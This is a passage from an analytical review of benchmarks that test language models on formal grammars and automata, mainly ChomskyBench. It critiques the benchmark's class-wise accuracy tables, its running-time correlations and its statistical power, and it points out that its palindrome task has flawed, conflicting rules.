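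The number of rules also does not determine difficulty by itself. In the word-order experiment, GPT-5 scored 21.2% with an 8,026-rule grammar that had the same scripts and word orders as the 8,037-rule one in the table. In an experiment on verb endings, GPT-5-mini scored 68.3% with 10,000 rules when neither language marked its verbs for person and number, compared with 1.3% at 8,037 rules in the table. These differences are too large to come from sampling error, so something about the particular vocabularies or sentences must matter too.

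Changing the script of the target language also lowered accuracy. GPT-5 did worse with Cyrillic letters than with Latin ones, and worse again with Hebrew letters. With Hebrew vowel marks, it got every sentence wrong at every length and grammar size. The derivations were the same as for the Latin sentences, so the drop came from difficulty writing unfamiliar sequences of characters.

Verb endings that mark person and number also greatly reduced accuracy. On grammars of 25 rules, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 99.6% to between 40% and 45% when either language had these endings. Part of this drop may come from the test itself. When only the source language had endings, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini had identical scores at each of the four smallest sizes (40.0%, 42.1%, 42.1% and 31.2%), which would be an odd coincidence unless neither model could have produced some of the expected translations.

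Scores that give partial credit understate the decline here too, most of all where the task is hardest. BLEU and chrF++, two standard measures in machine translation, give credit for overlapping words or characters, much as pass ratio gives credit for correct parts of an answer. On the largest grammar, GPT-5-mini scored 44% on chrF++, although only 1.3% of its translations were correct. Between the smallest and largest grammars, GPT-5's chrF++ score fell only from 99.8% to 90.9%, while its exact accuracy halved.

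### Recognition and generation on the same grammars

RELIC and the translation tests used different grammars and different models, so their scores do not show which kind of task is harder. Li, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs*, tested both kinds of task on the same new grammars. Each grammar defines a small programming language that moves a robot around a grid, with loops and conditions that can be nested. The keywords were random strings such as "v_takv", so that models could not rely on knowing what "loop" means.

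The models had three tasks, with 200 examples of each. They judged whether a given program was valid, wrote any program that would bring the robot to a given final state, and translated step-by-step instructions into a program with the same structure. The reference programs could nest up to ten levels deep.

| Model | Judged validity correctly | Free program was valid | Translated program was valid | Translated program had the exact structure |
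|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 92.0% | 96.0% | 40.0% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86.0% | 100% | 68.5% | 39.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 83.5% | 100% | 65.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 95.5% | 38.0% | 10.0% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 41.0% | 91.5% | 8.5% | 2.5% |

Half of the programs in the judging task were valid, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-5.2 scored 75%, equivalent to working out about half of the answers and guessing the rest, yet 95.5% of the programs it wrote freely were valid. The other models in the table were also better at writing valid programs than at recognising them. This agrees with Peyrichou's point that recognising context-free languages takes more computation than free generation.

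A free program can also have a much shorter derivation than the reference program. One task required a robot that starts at the origin facing north to end 46 squares north, facing west. A single move and a left turn are enough, with no nesting. A model that avoids loops and conditions avoids most of the ways to break the grammar. Weak models still wrote some invalid programs, and only 1% of Qwen3-8B's free programs were valid.

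In the translation task, the model has to produce one particular derivation instead of choosing its own, and the output is long. Validity dropped by 31.5 to 83 points for the models in the table. The strictest score, which requires the exact structure, also penalises some sensible answers. GPT-5-mini's translations brought the robot to the right final state 60.5% of the time but had the exact structure only 6% of the time. A common cause of such mismatches is that models evaluate an expression like (4 × 0) + 4 and write 4 instead of copying it. This breaks the instruction to keep the structure, but it isn't a grammar error.

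Li and colleagues tested one model, Mimo-V2-flash, at different nesting depths. The share of valid translations fell from 42% at depth 2 to 21.5% at depth 10 and 10% at depth 20. This is close to a constant proportional loss of about 8% per extra level, both between depths 2 and 10 and between depths 10 and 20, though they describe it as a sharp, non-linear decay. At that rate, only about half of the translations would be valid even with no nesting, so depth is not the model's only problem with these grammars.

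The share with the exact structure fell faster, from 39% to 9% to 0.5% (one program out of 200). Without a chain of thought, only 9.5% of translations were valid even at depth 2. Deeper programs in this test also tend to be longer and contain more expressions, because the generator adds statements at every level. The measured loss per level therefore includes the effects of both length and nesting.

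## ChomskyBench and the correlation between program running time and success

Li and colleagues varied nesting depth within one family of small programming languages, whereas ChomskyBench covers the whole Chomsky hierarchy, from finite automata to Turing machines. In April 2026, Dong and colleagues used it to test whether models fail more often on tasks that need more computational steps. They measured the steps by the running time of an ordinary program that solves the same task. Within each class of languages, they correlated this time with the share of the answer that a model got right. Of the 50 correlations, 35 are negative, as expected if longer computations are harder. The other 15 are positive, eight of them in the simplest class.

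### How the tasks are built and scored

ChomskyBench has 115 tasks in five classes: regular, deterministic context-free, non-deterministic context-free, context-sensitive and recursively enumerable. A stack machine can recognize a deterministic context-free language without ever having more than one possible move. For a^n b^n, it switches from adding markers to removing them at the first b. Even-length palindromes such as abba form a non-deterministic language, because nothing in the string marks the middle. The stack machine has to guess when to switch, and a program that simulates it has to try the alternatives.

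About 15% of the tasks come from textbooks. Five researchers wrote the rest and spent about 860 hours on the whole benchmark. Each task has a size parameter, such as the length of the string or the number of symbols to count, and a program can generate new instances at any size. Most of the tasks are new, so models are unlikely to have seen them in training. A contamination check on DeepSeek V3.1 showed no sign of memorisation.

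A ChomskyBench answer usually has several parts, which can include the machine's verdict and details of its run, such as the step count in the palindrome task. Correct guesses are therefore rarer than on RELIC's yes/no questions. A program checks every part, and Dong and colleagues report both exact accuracy and the pass ratio.

The ChomskyBench evaluation covered 12 models from 2024 and 2025, six closed and six open. Each model received the task without worked examples or tools and answered once at temperature 0. Temperature controls the randomness in choosing each token, and at 0 a model should give nearly the same answer every time.

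The temperature setting probably had no effect on o3 and GPT-5. According to Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models, reasoning models such as o3 do not support the setting. According to an error message quoted in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, GPT-5-mini accepts only the default value of 1. Dong and colleagues sent their requests through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers and by default may choose ones that do not support every setting. The scores of o3 and GPT-5 are therefore probably based on one random draw per task.

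### A task whose printed rules cannot give the expected result

The team split into two groups to catch mistakes. One group wrote the task specifications and the programs that generate test cases, and the other independently wrote the programs that check answers. A task entered the benchmark only if the two groups' results matched. This catches programming errors but can miss a prompt that leaves out something the model needs.

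The palindrome task, which Dong and colleagues print as their example, has this problem. Besides containing conflicting moves, its rules lack any move for a head that reads the marks Z or W, which the machine itself writes. Started on the first letter of abba, the machine can run like this:

| Step | What the machine does | Tape afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marks the first a with X | Xbba |
| 2–3 | Moves right past both b's | Xbba |
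| 4 | Marks the last a with Z | XbbZ |
| 5–7 | Goes back to the X, then one square right | XbbZ |
| 8 | Marks the first b with Y | XYbZ |
| 9 | Marks the second b with W | XYWZ |
| 10 | Moves right from the Y | XYWZ |
| 11 | Reads W, and no rule applies | XYWZ |

To accept, the machine has to reach the end marker in its starting state, and the Z and W prevent that. Choosing differently at the conflicting rules doesn't help, because every such run either gets stuck on a Z or W or goes back and forth forever. Yet the prompt describes the machine as recognising even-length palindromes, and abba is one. If the checking program accepts abba, a model that follows the printed rules exactly will get the final state wrong.

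This is one of 115 tasks, and it may be unusual. But flaws like this would lower every model's score even when the models reason correctly, so the absolute scores warrant some caution.

### Accuracy by class

| Model | Regular | Deterministic context-free | Non-deterministic context-free | Context-sensitive | Recursively enumerable | Overall accuracy | Overall pass ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
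| o3 | 33.3% | 20.7% | 28.6% | 25.0% | 21.7% | 27.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.7% | 20.7% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 13.0% | 23.5% | 53.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 20.7% | 23.8% | 7.1% | 13.0% | 20.9% | 55.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 29.2% | 17.2% | 23.8% | 10.7% | 17.4% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.0% | 6.9% | 19.0% | 21.4% | 21.7% | 20.0% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0% | 10.3% | 28.6% | 14.3% | 8.7% | 18.3% | 48.6% |
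| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.0% | 13.8% | 14.3% | 3.6% | 8.7% | 13.9% | 45.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.8% | 18.3% | 21.9% | 9.1% | 9.5% | 12.5% | 41.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.2% | 4.8% | 3.6% | 4.3% | 9.6% | 41.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.7% | 6.9% | 0% | 3.6% | 4.3% | 7.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 7.1% | 4.3% | 5.2% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 8.3% | 3.4% | 4.8% | 3.6% | 0% | 4.3% | 35.5% |
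| Average of the 12 | 22.4% | 13.0% | 15.7% | 10.3% | 10.6% | | |

The best model, o3, solved 32 tasks completely. Its pass ratio is about twice its exact accuracy, and the multiple is much larger for weak models. Llama 4 Maverick solved 7% of the tasks but got 43% of the parts right, some of them presumably by guessing, since many parts have only a few plausible values.

These scores are low for tasks that mostly require following rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro ran nearly all of Wu and colleagues' tag systems without an error but solved only a quarter of ChomskyBench's regular tasks. Flawed prompts may explain part of the difference, as may questions that ask for several exact quantities at once.

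The table is also inconsistent. The class scores of eleven models fit classes of 24, 29, 21, 28 and 23 tasks, which add up to 125, but their overall scores equal the number of solved tasks divided by 115. A voting experiment in the same paper fits classes of 22, 26, 17, 27 and 23 tasks, which add up to 115. Either the overall scores are about 9% too high, and o3's should be 25.6%, or most of the class scores are too low. The ranking of the models is the same either way.

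DeepSeek V3.1 is the exception among the twelve. A single answer per task would give a whole number of solved tasks, but its 5.8% on regular tasks works out to a little over one. Its scores match the baseline of an experiment with 32 answers per task at temperature 0.6, so they are probably averages over those answers.

### Whether difficulty follows the hierarchy

Dong and colleagues conclude that performance is "strictly stratified by the Chomsky Hierarchy" and falls monotonically from one class to the next. Only Qwen3-235B fits this description across all five classes. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Coder-30B also fit if the two context-free classes are combined to match the hierarchy's four levels.

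The paper's main example is o3, whose accuracy falls from 28.6% (6 of 21 tasks) on non-deterministic context-free tasks to 25.0% (7 of 28) on context-sensitive ones and 21.7% (5 of 23) on recursively enumerable ones. These differences are small, and the comparison leaves out the deterministic context-free tasks, which should be easier than all three. o3 scored 20.7% on them, its lowest result.

GPT-5's results depart even more clearly from the expected order. It solved 2 of 29 deterministic context-free tasks (7%) and between 19% and 25% of the tasks in each of the other classes. DeepSeek V3.1 did worst on regular tasks, the lowest class in the hierarchy.

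Dong and colleagues write that most models do worse on non-deterministic tasks than on deterministic ones. They treat o3's better result on non-deterministic tasks as an exception, and suggest that its reasoning is good at exploring several possible derivations. But in their table, eight of the twelve models had higher exact accuracy on the non-deterministic tasks, three had lower, and Qwen3-30B solved no tasks of either kind. Six models had a higher pass ratio on the non-deterministic tasks, and six on the deterministic ones. An explanation therefore also has to cover models such as Kimi K2, which answers without a long chain of thought. Models may not simulate a guessing stack machine at all. For example, a model can check a palindrome without guessing by comparing its two ends.

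The evidence is stronger for a drop between context-free and context-sensitive languages, which Dong and colleagues call a performance cliff. Nine of the twelve models scored lower on context-sensitive tasks than on non-deterministic context-free ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 23.8% to 7.1%. The average pass ratio also fell, from about 45% in the three lower classes to 37%. But the comparison depends on which context-free class is used. Average accuracy on deterministic context-free tasks was 13.0%, only slightly higher than the 10.3% on context-sensitive ones, and o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all did better on the context-sensitive tasks than on the deterministic context-free ones. The largest drop in average accuracy, from 22.4% to 13.0%, is between regular and deterministic context-free tasks.

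Dong and colleagues attribute the sharp drop in accuracy to the architecture, arguing that language models lack the core mechanisms for applying rules that depend on context. The scores don't support a claim that strong. Recognising a^n b^n c^n, the standard example of a context-sensitive language, requires only counting and comparing, as a^n b^n does, and a transformer can do both. Dong and colleagues themselves conclude from their repeated-sampling experiments that the limits they found are in efficiency, not absolute capability.

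The ChomskyBench paper also maps the language classes to software tasks. Regular languages correspond to recognising tokens and searching logs, context-free languages to parsing syntax, context-sensitive languages to checking types and variable scopes, and recursively enumerable languages to full formal verification. The paper describes models as having "reasonable competence" at the regular level, which is generous because the average model solved only 22% of the regular tasks and the best solved 42%.

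### The fall with input length

Dong and colleagues also plot accuracy and pass ratio against input length. Both scores fall for all the models as inputs get longer. They describe the drop as sharp rather than gradual, and say that it affects the simpler classes too. They give no percentages in the text, so the size of the drop is hard to compare with the declines that Petty and colleagues measured.

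The figure probably compares different tasks. The scores in the main table are consistent with one instance per task, and if the figure uses the same answers, a long input and a short one usually come from different languages with different questions. Dong and colleagues gave the classes overlapping ranges of length because higher classes tend to need longer strings. They report that accuracy fell much more steeply from class to class than it did with length inside a class, which is surprising because average accuracy was almost the same on context-sensitive and recursively enumerable tasks.

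### Using a program's running time to count steps

The correlation test is a more direct attempt to relate success to the number of steps. For each task, Dong and colleagues timed a conventional program that solves it. They treat this time as a proxy for the task's intrinsic complexity, reasoning that a longer run means more steps. For each model and class, they then computed the Pearson correlation between the program's running time and the model's pass ratio on the tasks.

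A negative coefficient means that the model tended to get fewer parts right on tasks whose programs ran longer. Computing the coefficient within a class keeps the kind of machine the same. If all the tasks were pooled, higher classes might have both slower programs and lower scores, and the correlation would then partly reflect the kind of machine.

Dong and colleagues report coefficients for ten of the twelve models, leaving out the two with 30 billion parameters.

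| Model | Regular | Deterministic context-free | Non-deterministic context-free | Context-sensitive | Recursively enumerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.39 | 0.10 | −0.62 | −0.06 | −0.31 |
| GPT-5 | −0.23 | 0.24 | −0.30 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.38 | −0.27 | −0.54 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 0.23 | −0.06 | −0.43 | −0.33 | −0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.14 | −0.25 | −0.20 | −0.28 | −0.25 |
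| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.19 | 0.34 | −0.60 | −0.31 | −0.20 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.14 | 0.02 | −0.24 | −0.31 | −0.17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.06 | 0.37 | −0.52 | −0.27 | −0.19 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.11 | −0.26 | −0.14 | 0.11 | −0.11 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.16 | −0.25 | −0.65 | −0.13 | −0.44 |

The classes differ much more than the models do:

| Class | Range of the ten coefficients | Average | Negative coefficients |
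|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | −0.23 to 0.39 | 0.13 | 2 of 10 |
| Deterministic context-free | −0.27 to 0.37 | 0.00 | 5 of 10 |
| Non-deterministic context-free | −0.65 to −0.14 | −0.42 | 10 of 10 |
| Context-sensitive | −0.33 to 0.11 | −0.18 | 8 of 10 |
| Recursively enumerable | −0.44 to −0.11 | −0.23 | 10 of 10 |

The correlation between running time and success is strongest in the non-deterministic context-free class, where o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1 all have coefficients of −0.60 or lower. In the recursively enumerable class the coefficients are also all negative, but most are close to −0.2. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash has a negative coefficient in every class. o3's coefficient for regular tasks is the highest in the table, and its coefficient for non-deterministic context-free tasks is one of the lowest.

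All ten coefficients in a class use the same tasks and running times, so they are not separate tests. Every program finished in under a millisecond on average, while the models took between 10 seconds (GPT-4o on deterministic context-free tasks) and nearly 6 minutes (Kimi K2 on context-sensitive ones). Dong and colleagues put the models at 10,000 to 350,000 times slower, but these factors assume a full millisecond for the program, so the true ones are larger.

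### The authors' explanation

Dong and colleagues interpret the mostly negative coefficients as a sign of a fundamental deficit in deductive reasoning. They argue that a model becomes less likely to succeed as a task needs more reasoning steps, which they call "a fatal flaw for formal reasoning". They say that models struggle to stay logically coherent over long chains of deduction, and that any formal system depends on this ability.

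The regular tasks are a problem for this explanation. A finite automaton only has to remember its current state, so a longer run adds steps without requiring more memory. If extra steps were enough to make models fail, regular tasks should show this most clearly, yet eight of the ten coefficients are positive. Dong and colleagues note that the negative correlations are concentrated in the more complex classes, but do not explain why regular tasks should differ. The runs may be too short. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of about one error in 485 steps on tag systems, a run of 50 steps would fail only about 10% of the time, and other differences between tasks could easily hide a decline that small.

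A constant error rate per step would make longer tasks fail more often, so even clearly negative coefficients do not show that models lose coherence as a derivation goes on. Scores for the final answer are consistent with either explanation.

To find out why models fail, Dong and colleagues used DeepSeek V3.1 to rate the wrong answers of seven models on a scale of 1 to 5. The criteria were whether a model correctly interpreted terms such as states and acceptance conditions, correctly applied the transition rules, and used the required output format.

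| Model | Terminology | Applying the rules | Output format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 4.38 | 3.98 | 4.35 |
| Kimi K2 | 4.30 | 3.83 | 4.29 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 4.26 | 3.77 | 4.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.09 | 3.53 | 4.52 |
| GPT-4o | 4.09 | 3.21 | 4.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.76 | 2.96 | 3.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.65 | 3.49 | 4.14 |

All seven models scored lowest on applying the rules, on average 0.54 points below their terminology scores, though the gap was only 0.16 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dong and colleagues conclude that models understand the formal rules but fail to carry them out step by step.

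The conclusion is plausible, and it fits the running-sum experiment, in which the parts of a step were easy separately but hard to combine. The ratings are weaker evidence. They cover only wrong answers, in which some rule has usually been misapplied, so a lower score for application is almost guaranteed. The judge solved only 12.5% of the tasks and also rated its own mistakes. The Decoder reports that in another study of grammar tasks, human reviewers agreed with o4-mini's judgments of models' solutions about 70% of the time. The ratings are also only loosely related to ability, since Gemini 2.5 Pro got the lowest score for terminology but solved nearly twice as many tasks as GPT-4o.

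Dong and colleagues also read the wrong answers and describe three common failures, which they say become more frequent higher in the hierarchy. In long runs, models lose track of the automaton's current state, then make wrong transitions or stop early. On deeply nested strings, they fail to maintain the equivalent of a stack. On languages like a^n b^n c^n, they cannot keep several counts consistent across the string.

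Panda and colleagues' results on arithmetic procedures support the first of these, since the share of first errors that came from losing track of the procedure grew with length there too. Dong and colleagues illustrate the second with a^n b^n for large n. A model can recognise that language by counting, so a failure might be a counting error unrelated to a stack, unless the question asks for the stack's contents along the way.

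## How much the running-time correlations can show

The failures that Dong and colleagues describe would explain a decline in accuracy as computational steps increase, but their evidence for such a decline is the running-time correlations. The 50 coefficients are weaker evidence than their number might suggest, because each rests on at most 29 tasks and all the models in a class faced the same ones. The running times are also a crude count of steps, because every program finished in under a millisecond. Non-deterministic context-free languages are the only class for which there is good reason to think that models did worse on tasks that take a program longer.

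### What 28 tasks can establish

Claude Sonnet 4 has a coefficient of −0.31 on the context-sensitive tasks. The accuracies in that class fit 28 tasks, and another 28 tasks of the same kind would have given a somewhat different coefficient. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true correlations that fit the data. The most common way to calculate it, according to *Underestimation of Pearson's product moment correlation statistic*, goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher in 1925. Fisher's method first converts the coefficient r to a scale on which chance errors have nearly the same size everywhere:

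z = ½ · ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

The Fisher transformation of r = −0.31 is z = −0.32. With n tasks, the standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3), or 0.2 for 28 tasks. The 95% confidence interval, z ± 1.96 standard errors, runs from −0.71 to 0.07, which corresponds to correlations from −0.61 to 0.07. The data are therefore consistent with both a strong tendency to fail on longer-running tasks and no tendency at all.

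Samples of this size give unreliable correlations in other fields too. *Neurofunctional underpinnings of individual differences in visual episodic memory performance*, a brain-imaging study, drew thousands of random samples of different sizes from its participants and recalculated the same correlations in each. In small samples, starting at 26 people, the correlations varied widely and sometimes changed sign. They became stable only in samples of more than about 500 people.

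Small samples can also hide a real decline in accuracy. If a model makes one error in 485 steps, as Gemini 2.5 Pro does on tag systems, and answers 24 tasks with lengths spread evenly between 5 and 100 steps, the expected correlation between length and success is only about −0.17. The coefficient would be positive in about one such experiment in five, and significantly negative by the usual test in only about one in eight. The mostly positive coefficients for regular tasks are therefore weak evidence that length doesn't reduce accuracy there. Dong and colleagues would need about 85 tasks in a class to detect a true correlation of −0.3 four times out of five.

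### Three different task counts

It is unclear how many tasks each coefficient was calculated from. Dong and colleagues list 15 non-deterministic context-free, 27 context-sensitive and 20 recursively enumerable tasks, but their reported accuracies do not match these counts. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on non-deterministic tasks is 0.238, which is 5/21. With 15 tasks, the nearest possible scores are 3/15 = 0.200 and 4/15 = 0.267. On recursively enumerable tasks, o3's accuracy is 0.217, which is 5/23, but the nearest possible scores with 20 tasks are 0.200 and 0.250. The context-sensitive count is off by one, because several models scored 0.036, which is 1/28, whereas 1/27 rounds to 0.037.

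The three listed classes have 62 tasks, which leaves 53 of the benchmark's 115 for the two simpler classes. The accuracies for those two fit sizes of 24 and 29, which add up to 53. The listed sizes and the accuracies seem to agree on the two simpler classes but differ by ten tasks on the other three. Perhaps some tasks were counted twice in the class scores, or the evaluation included ten tasks that the list omits. The results of the voting experiment fit a third set of sizes, with 17 non-deterministic tasks.

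With fewer tasks, a correlation coefficient has to be larger to be significant at the 5% level, meaning that unrelated quantities would produce one at least that large, in either direction, only 5% of the time.

| Class | Tasks listed | Tasks that fit the accuracies | Size needed at the 5% level | Coefficients that reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53 with the next class | 24 | 0.40 | None |
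| Deterministic context-free | See above | 29 | 0.37 | One positive, just |
| Non-deterministic context-free | 15 | 21 | 0.43 to 0.51 | Five negative |
| Context-sensitive | 27 | 28 | 0.37 to 0.38 | None |
| Recursively enumerable | 20 | 23 | 0.41 to 0.44 | One negative, if there were 23 tasks |

Five or six of the 35 negative coefficients pass the threshold. Five are in the non-deterministic class and belong to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1. They pass whether the class has 15, 17 or 21 tasks. The possible sixth is DeepSeek V3.1's −0.44 on recursively enumerable tasks. Llama 4 Maverick's positive coefficient of 0.37 on deterministic context-free tasks just passes, but it would fall short with the 26 tasks of the voting experiment.

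### Fifty tests of the same few tasks

With 50 tests at the 5% level, two or three would be significant by chance on average even if running time had nothing to do with success. The Bonferroni correction, a common remedy, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it here to 0.1%. A coefficient would then need a size of about 0.65 with 21 tasks, or about 0.74 with 15. DeepSeek V3.1's −0.65 is right at the lower of these limits, and every other coefficient falls short. The correction is too strict here because it is designed for the worst case and many of the 50 tests overlap.

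The overlap matters because all the models in a class were tested on the same tasks, with the same running times. If the tasks with the slowest programs are also hard for some other reason, such as a confusing prompt, most models will do badly on them and most coefficients will be negative. Petty and colleagues found this kind of agreement on RELIC, where the same grammars were hard for most models.

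The overlap can make it much more likely that all ten coefficients in a class are negative by chance. If running time has no relation to success, and the scores of any two models have a correlation of 0.5 across tasks, the chance errors in their two coefficients also have a correlation of about 0.5. The probability that all ten coefficients are negative is then 1 in 11, compared with 1 in 1,024 for ten independent experiments.

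The same reasoning applies to the total. If the 50 coefficients were independent and each equally likely to be positive or negative, 35 or more would be negative only about once in 300 times. But the coefficients come from only five sets of tasks. The average coefficient is clearly negative in three sets, zero in one and positive in one, which could easily happen by chance.

In the recursively enumerable class, the ten coefficients appear to have correlated errors. Eight lie between −0.17 and −0.31, and the standard deviation of all ten is 0.09. Coefficients from ten independent samples of 23 tasks would have a standard deviation of about 0.20, even if every model had the same true correlation. In the non-deterministic class, the coefficients vary about as much as independent ones would, so either the models had less in common there or running time affected some models more than others.

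A better test would average the models' pass ratios on each task and correlate that average with running time, giving one coefficient per class. Assuming the ten models' scores vary by similar amounts, the coefficient for the non-deterministic class would be about −0.70 if any two models' scores had a correlation of 0.3, −0.57 if it were 0.5, and −0.47 if it were 0.8. With five classes to test, the Bonferroni threshold is 1%, which requires a coefficient of at least 0.54 in absolute value for 21 tasks and 0.63 for 15. The non-deterministic class would probably meet that threshold with 21 tasks but might not with 15.

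### One slow task can make a correlation

These thresholds all assume that the data are roughly bell-shaped. Pass ratios are not, since they can take only a few values between 0 and 1, and running times often aren't either, because a few programs may take much longer than the rest. Pernet, Wilcox and Rousselet (2013), in *Robust Correlation Analyses*, warn that a single outlier can make a Pearson correlation highly inaccurate. An example in *Better Ways to Improve Standards in Brain-Behavior Correlation Analysis* has 17 data points, including some outliers, and a correlation of 0.49. Fisher's method gives a confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.79. The bootstrap, which resamples the data points many times, gives −0.19 to 0.87, which includes zero, so there may be no correlation.

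How much could one task do in ChomskyBench? Suppose that one program in a class of n tasks takes far longer than all the others, so that the differences among the others hardly count. The Pearson coefficient then reduces to

r = (y − ȳ) / (s · √(n − 1))

where y is the model's pass ratio on the slow task, and ȳ and s are the average and standard deviation of its pass ratios on all the tasks. The average pass ratio on recursively enumerable tasks, for the ten models with coefficients, was 0.43. If a model got every part of the slow task wrong, and its pass ratios had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.4, its coefficient would be between −0.31 and −0.23. The average of the ten published coefficients is −0.23.

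A single Turing machine with an unusually long run, which every model got wrong, could produce most of that row of the table, including how close together the coefficients are. Readers can't tell from the published numbers whether this happened, because Dong and colleagues print the program times only as "< 0.001" seconds, which leaves their spread unknown. A plot of pass ratio against running time for each class would show whether it did.

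### Straight lines and ranks

Even without outliers, the curve that the p^n model of independent errors predicts can weaken a Pearson coefficient. Take a model with a per-step accuracy of 99% and eight tasks, each twice as long as the one before:

| Steps | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 640 | 1,280 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 82% | 67% | 45% | 20% | 4% | 0.2% | 0.0003% |

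The Pearson coefficient is only −0.73 because the curve is steep at first and then flat. If the same model, with the same error rate, were tested on eight tasks of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 80 steps, the curve would be almost straight over that range and the coefficient would be −0.99. Coefficients from different classes of ChomskyBench are therefore comparable only if the running times cover similar ranges.

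The coefficient also doesn't measure how steep the decline is. A straight-line fall in success rate gives −1 whether it goes from 90% to 80% or from 90% to zero. Even a coefficient close to −1 would not give the per-step accuracy, which is needed to predict how a model will do on a longer task.

A rank correlation, usually Spearman's, replaces each value with its rank, from smallest to largest, and calculates the Pearson coefficient of the ranks. In the table above, every longer task has a lower success rate, so the rank correlation is −1 regardless of the curve's shape. Using ranks also limits the effect of outliers. With 23 tasks, the slow task that could produce a Pearson coefficient of −0.23 would contribute only about −0.1 to a rank correlation, because its rank is one above that of the next slowest task, however long it ran.

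Ranks are less reliable, though, if most programs in a class took nearly the same time. Their order then depends on small timing errors, and the rank correlation gives that random order as much weight as a real one. Many tasks also have tied pass ratios, since an answer with four parts can score only 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Using the logarithm of the running time instead gives −0.97 in the example and keeps more information than ranks do, but it would magnify timing errors on the shortest runs.

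### Timing programs that run for microseconds

Dong and colleagues print Python verification code for the palindrome task. Starting Python usually takes ten milliseconds or more, so times under one millisecond must have been measured inside a program that was already running. Simulating one transition in Python takes roughly a microsecond or less, so a run of 50 transitions would take at most tens of microseconds. A brief interruption by the operating system can last longer than that.

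Careful timing takes some effort even for slower programs. Benchmarks Game's *As-of 2025, BenchExec* compares the speed of programs in different languages on a machine with no other load and no network connection. Its procedure clears the file caches, runs each program repeatedly and leaves the first measurement out of the average. Dong and colleagues report recording the time of every model call, but in describing their set-up they do not explain how they timed the programs, on what machine or how often.

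Random timing errors weaken correlations. If half of the variation in the measured times is noise, a true correlation of −0.5 will appear as about −0.35. This noise cannot explain the strong coefficients in the non-deterministic class, and it may be hiding real declines in the other classes.

Systematic errors can push the coefficient in either direction. Adding the same start-up time to every program would leave a Pearson coefficient unchanged, but start-up time probably varies. A simulator has to build its table of rules before its first move, and a machine with 40 rules takes longer to set up than one with five. For short runs, the measured time may then depend more on the number of rules than on the number of steps. A model also has to read those rules, and on RELIC more rules meant lower accuracy.

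The time per step varies as well. A Python loop is much slower than a built-in function that does the same work. For the same a^n b^n question, a program that simulates the stack machine could take many times longer than one that counts the letters, and the model may use either method.

Counting transitions avoids these problems. The count is the same on every computer, has no noise, and is the quantity that the argument about reasoning steps concerns. The benchmark already has this count for some tasks, so using it would have required no further experiments. In the palindrome task, for example, the checking program calculates the number of steps because the model has to report it. The counts would still depend on the method, so they are better suited to tasks that tell the model which machine to run than to tasks that only ask whether a string belongs to a language.

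### A machine with two rules for the same situation

The correlations also assume that a low pass ratio reflects a mistake by the model. For the palindrome machine this is doubtful. Its printed rules conflict in two places:

| State and symbol read | One printed rule | The other printed rule |
|---|---|---|
| q1, a | Keep the a, stay in q1, move right | Write Z, go to q3, move left |
| q2, b | Keep the b, stay in q2, move right | Write W, go to q3, move left |

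The checking program selects between them using the head's position, its past directions, and the rest of the tape. An automaton of this kind may use only its state and the symbol under its head, so the program computes the expected answer with a different machine from the one in the prompt.

If we read the two rules as a free choice, as in a non-deterministic machine, then abba has several possible runs and no single step count. In one run, the machine turns around as soon as it reads the last a and is ready to start on the second letter after 7 steps. In another, it first goes on to the end marker and reaches the same point after 9 steps.

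The head's starting position is also uncertain because the prompt does not specify it. The checking program puts an end marker on each side of the input. If the head starts on the left marker, the rule for an empty input applies and the machine accepts after one step.

A textbook machine in O'Reilly's *Chapter 12* accepts palindromes of odd and even length. It avoids the problem by using separate states for moving right and for erasing the last letter. It can enter the erasing state only after passing the end of the string, so moving on and erasing are never both possible at the same step. The machine accepts abba after exactly 15 moves.

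Suppose two models attempt this task. The first follows the printed rules exactly until the machine gets stuck, with two marks of each kind on the tape. The second ignores the rules, notices that abba is a palindrome, and answers that the machine accepts it and leaves two marks of each kind. If the expected answer is acceptance with two marks of each kind, ChomskyBench would mark two of the first model's four parts correct and at least three of the second's. Both models would probably get the number of steps wrong and so fail on exact accuracy. Dong and colleagues would also classify the first model's answer as an error in applying the rules.

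The cross-check between the two teams could not catch this. The README of nuprl's *PLBench*, a planned benchmark of compiler tasks, lists among the hard parts of building a benchmark making sure that failures come from the agent's limits and not from an underspecified task or unfair grading. For ChomskyBench, a simple test would be to run the printed rules literally and flag every task in which two rules compete or no rule applies.

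If faulty tasks are spread evenly over short and long runs, they add noise and weaken the correlations. But machines with many states and rules are harder to write down without a mistake, and they may also take longer to run. In that case, more of the slow tasks would be faulty, and running time would correlate negatively with success even for a model that followed every printed rule.

### What remains of the correlation

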